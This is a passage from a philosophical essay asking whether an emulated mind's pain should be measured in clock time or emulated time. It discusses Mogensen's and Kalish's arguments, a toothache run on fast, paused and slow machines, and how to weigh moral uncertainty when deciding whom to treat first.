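times the usual amount. With frames of 20 milliseconds and gaps of 60, the pain could become at most four times as bad. To become a thousand times as bad, people would have to be unconscious for 99.9 per cent of their waking lives. And even then the pain would be worse because it took up more clock time, which is no help to anyone who thinks subjective time matters in itself.

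This explanation implies no increase for an emulation. It requires the gaps to shrink while the frames stay the same length, but at k = 1,000 both shrink by the same factor, so the emulation would be in pain for the same share of each clock minute as a person.

### Simone's copies

Many people find a simpler argument convincing. Mogensen imagines a woman called Simone whose every neural event is recorded from birth to death. Engineers later use the recordings to rerun her life as software several times, once over decades and once in less than an hour. If software can be conscious, each copy has the same childhood, the same headaches and the same old age, and none can tell how fast it is running. Surely these lives are equally good or bad for the one who lives them, as far as feelings go. If so, clock time can't be what matters.

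Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) states the underlying principle that if two experiences are exactly alike for the people who have them, they have the same value. The post also considers the objection that ten minutes of pain is worse than five because it contains ten one-minute pains instead of five, and more pain is worse than less. Vacchablogga replies that more pain is worse only if everything else is equal, and here the rate of experience differs.

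Mogensen denies that the copies' lives must be equally good. Judging whether two experiences are alike from the inside requires deciding which moment of one to compare with which moment of the other. If moments are matched by clock time, the lives are not alike, since ten minutes after the start the fast copy may be at university while the slow one is a newborn. The lives match perfectly when compared at the same points in the program, but to compare them this way is already to assume that emulated time is the right measure.

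Mogensen shows that one life can be worse than another even if some way of pairing off their moments makes every pair match. Suppose a mind with almost no memory exists for one second in constant pain, and another such mind exists for two seconds in the same constant pain. Pairing each moment t of the short life with the moment 2t of the long one makes every pair match. If that were enough to make the lives equally bad, these two would be, yet the second contains twice as much pain.

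This refutes one argument for emulated time, but it is only a weak objection to using emulated time as a measure. At k = 1, two seconds of constant pain involves twice as much emulated time as one second, so someone who counts emulated time agrees that the longer pain is worse.

Mogensen also answers an argument from computation. The standard mathematical model of a computer specifies the states the computer passes through but not how long it spends in each. If a mind is a computation, the argument goes, the time it takes to run should make no difference to the mind. Mogensen replies that the model leaves out time because it is an abstraction, and that it must be incomplete because experience clearly unfolds in time.

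In an online discussion of the paper, one reader tried to defend the argument without mentioning computation. The reader imagined two identical brains going through the same physical events, one twice as fast as the other, and thought any plausible theory should say that they contain the same total pleasure and pain. Mogensen answered that this description leaves out time, just as the computer model does. The reader then asked what fact about consciousness such a description fails to explain, and Mogensen said only that experience unfolds in time. Neither had much more to add, which suggests that their disagreement came down to different starting assumptions.

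Mogensen criticizes the case for subjective time but doesn't try to prove that clock time is the right measure. In the working paper, he gives some credence to the idea that neither kind of duration matters in itself and that something else explains why longer pains are worse.

### How much is happening to someone

Kalish gives the fullest reply in *The Subject in Subjective Time*. Kalish first argues that experience has to keep pace with the brain's activity. If a spell slowed down everything in a person's head except the stream of experience, the person would experience a conversation before it took place. Mogensen could accept this much, since he grants that Simone's fast copy has all her experiences.

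Kalish then borrows an arcade game from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, in which a player lives an entire human life in a few minutes. If people took off the headset and learned that their own lives so far, with everyone they had loved, were one turn at the machine, few would accept that those lives had counted for only a few minutes. Kalish admits that the case is hard to interpret, because a player with false memories of a long life would feel the same on waking. Memory can't be what makes the difference, because nobody would agree to surgery without an anaesthetic just because a drug would erase the memory of it.

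Kalish agrees with Arstila and Phillips that felt duration depends on the speed of thought, but only of certain kinds of thought. When ordinary thoughts speed up, a person's mind races. If the processes that do the perceiving sped up as well, the world would seem to slow down. Kalish suggests that these processes are, in a sense, the person. Mogensen's claim that faster thoughts don't make a pain worse seems convincing because readers imagine only ordinary thoughts speeding up, but in an emulation at k = 1,000, the processes that do the perceiving speed up too.

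This leads to two ways of adding up a life. One treats people as containers of welfare and asks how much pain there is in the world at each moment. If E(t) is how bad things are at clock time t, the total is

∫ E(t) dt

The other asks how much pain is happening to someone. It weights each moment by T′(t), the rate at which the subject's own processing advances:

∫ E(t) T′(t) dt

For a uniformly fast emulation, T′ is k. If a steady pain has a badness of 5 per minute, its total badness over one clock minute at k = 1,000 is 5 by the first formula and 5,000 by the second.

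To show that the second formula is not a trick, Kalish compares experience with other things that happen in a brain. If a brain uses up a million molecules of a hormone during a thought, then at half speed it still uses a million, over twice the time. Someone who took a snapshot every millisecond and added up the molecules in use in each one would get twice the total, but nobody would say the brain had used twice as much hormone. Kalish argues that adding up pain by the clock makes the same mistake.

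Whether it is a mistake to measure pain by the clock depends on what pain is like. A fever of 39 °C that lasts two days is twice as long as one that lasts a day, however much the body does in that time, because temperature is a level and doesn't get used up. If pain is also a level, the clock seems the natural way to measure how much of it there was. If pain is more like the hormone, Kalish is right. The hormone example shows that measuring by the clock is a choice, but not that it is the wrong choice.

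Mogensen's main objection, as Kalish reports it, is that people might identify more with their feelings than with their thoughts, in which case the speed of thought wouldn't determine the weight. Kalish takes this seriously and lists further problems, including the case of the constant pain that lasts one second or two, and the possibility that one part of the mind governs how fast time seems to pass and another governs how much experience there is. Kalish says of the argument itself, "I can almost believe it".

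### One toothache, run three ways

To compare the views, suppose the same program, which covers one hour of toothache, runs on three machines. The first runs it at k = 1,000 and finishes in 3.6 seconds. The second computes each step just as quickly but pauses between steps, so it takes one hour. The third has slow parts and takes 100 hours (k = 0.01).

| What counts | Fast | Paused between steps | Slow |
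|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated time | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Clock time from start to finish | 3.6 seconds | 1 hour | 100 hours |
| Clock time while the machine is computing | 3.6 seconds | 3.6 seconds | 100 hours |

The paused machine is a problem for the view that clock time is what counts. Another reader in the online discussion pointed out that lowering a processor's clock speed doesn't slow the signals inside it, but only lengthens the wait between rounds of signals. Such a wait seems no more important than time spent unconscious. If so, only the computing time counts. But then a toothache at k = 1 is a thousand times worse on slow parts than on fast parts with added waits, even though the program passes through the same states on the same schedule.

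If instead the waits do count, because the machine still holds the pain in its memory, then an operator who stops the program halfway through for a week has caused a week of toothache, even though nothing happened in the machine during that week. In brains, an experience may survive a short pause but not a long one. Applying this to computers would require a cut-off, and no one has proposed one.

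The slow machine raises a different problem for counting by the clock. Lu and colleagues' human-sized network took at least 65 seconds to simulate each second of activity. If a network like that could feel pain, a toothache it remembered as lasting an hour would count as nearly three days of pain. Pleasure would be counted the same way, so if halving the speed halved the computing needed per clock hour, running contented emulations as slowly as the hardware allowed would produce the most happiness from a given amount of computing. This is an uncomfortable conclusion, though people who count clock time could accept it.

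Counting emulated time is appealing largely because it gives the same answer in every column. But it measures the biological time that a program reproduces, and a program that wasn't modelled on a brain has no such time, just as a language model has no k. Mogensen raises a similar difficulty about comparing species. Very different minds may share no unit for an amount of thought, in which case asking which has more would be like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. So if a digital mind of some new design could suffer, its subjective time would count under Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle, but the principle doesn't provide a way to measure that time.

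For emulated brains, counting emulated time seems to me the more defensible of the two measures, mainly because of the paused machine.

 The case isn't closed, since no one knows how a computer's states would correspond to moments of experience, or whether they would at all.

### Comparing lives without an answer

An emulation at k = 1,000 completes 80 emulated years in 29 days. If its owner then deletes it, has it had a full human lifespan or a month? The answer matters most for pleasures and pains, and less for desires. As the reader who gave the example of two identical brains pointed out, someone who wants to marry, or wants less suffering in the world, doesn't want it twice as much when running twice as fast.

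One way to handle the uncertainty is to average. In an online summary of his paper, Mogensen put the chance that animals differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally at 10 to 30 per cent. Suppose someone gives emulated time a 10 per cent chance of being the right measure and clock time 90 per cent. A clock minute of the emulation's pain is then worth, in minutes of human pain,

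(0.1 × 1,000) + (0.9 × 1) = 100.9

So even a sceptic would treat the emulation's pain as about a hundred times as urgent. But the sum can also start from the other end. Take the emulation's minute as the unit, and a human minute is worth a thousandth of it if emulated time counts and the same amount if clock time does:

(0.1 × 0.001) + (0.9 × 1) = 0.9001

This calculation makes the emulation's minute worth only 1.1 human minutes. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because each holds a different quantity fixed. One reason to prefer the first is that the two measures of time agree about a human minute and disagree only about the emulation's. However, the first calculation lets small probabilities dominate the result. At k = 1,000,000, a 1 per cent chance that emulated time counts would make the emulation's pain 10,000 times as urgent as a person's.

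Some decisions don't require an average. If an emulation has to go through a painful procedure of fixed emulated length, running it fast shortens the procedure by the clock without lengthening it in emulated time. A four-year prison sentence, one of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's examples, would last 4,000 emulated years at k = 1,000 if a court measured it by the clock. To keep the sentence within four years on both measures, the court would have to release the prisoner after about a day and a half.

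Suppose a fast emulation and a person are in equal pain, and one doctor can treat only one at a time. If the doctor treats the emulation first, the person is in pain for a few more minutes. If the doctor treats the person first, the emulation is in pain for the same few minutes by the clock, but for days of emulated time. The doctor should therefore treat the emulation first, unless the doctor can pause it. If a paused mind feels nothing, the doctor can pause the emulation, treat the person, and restart the emulation when there is time to treat it.
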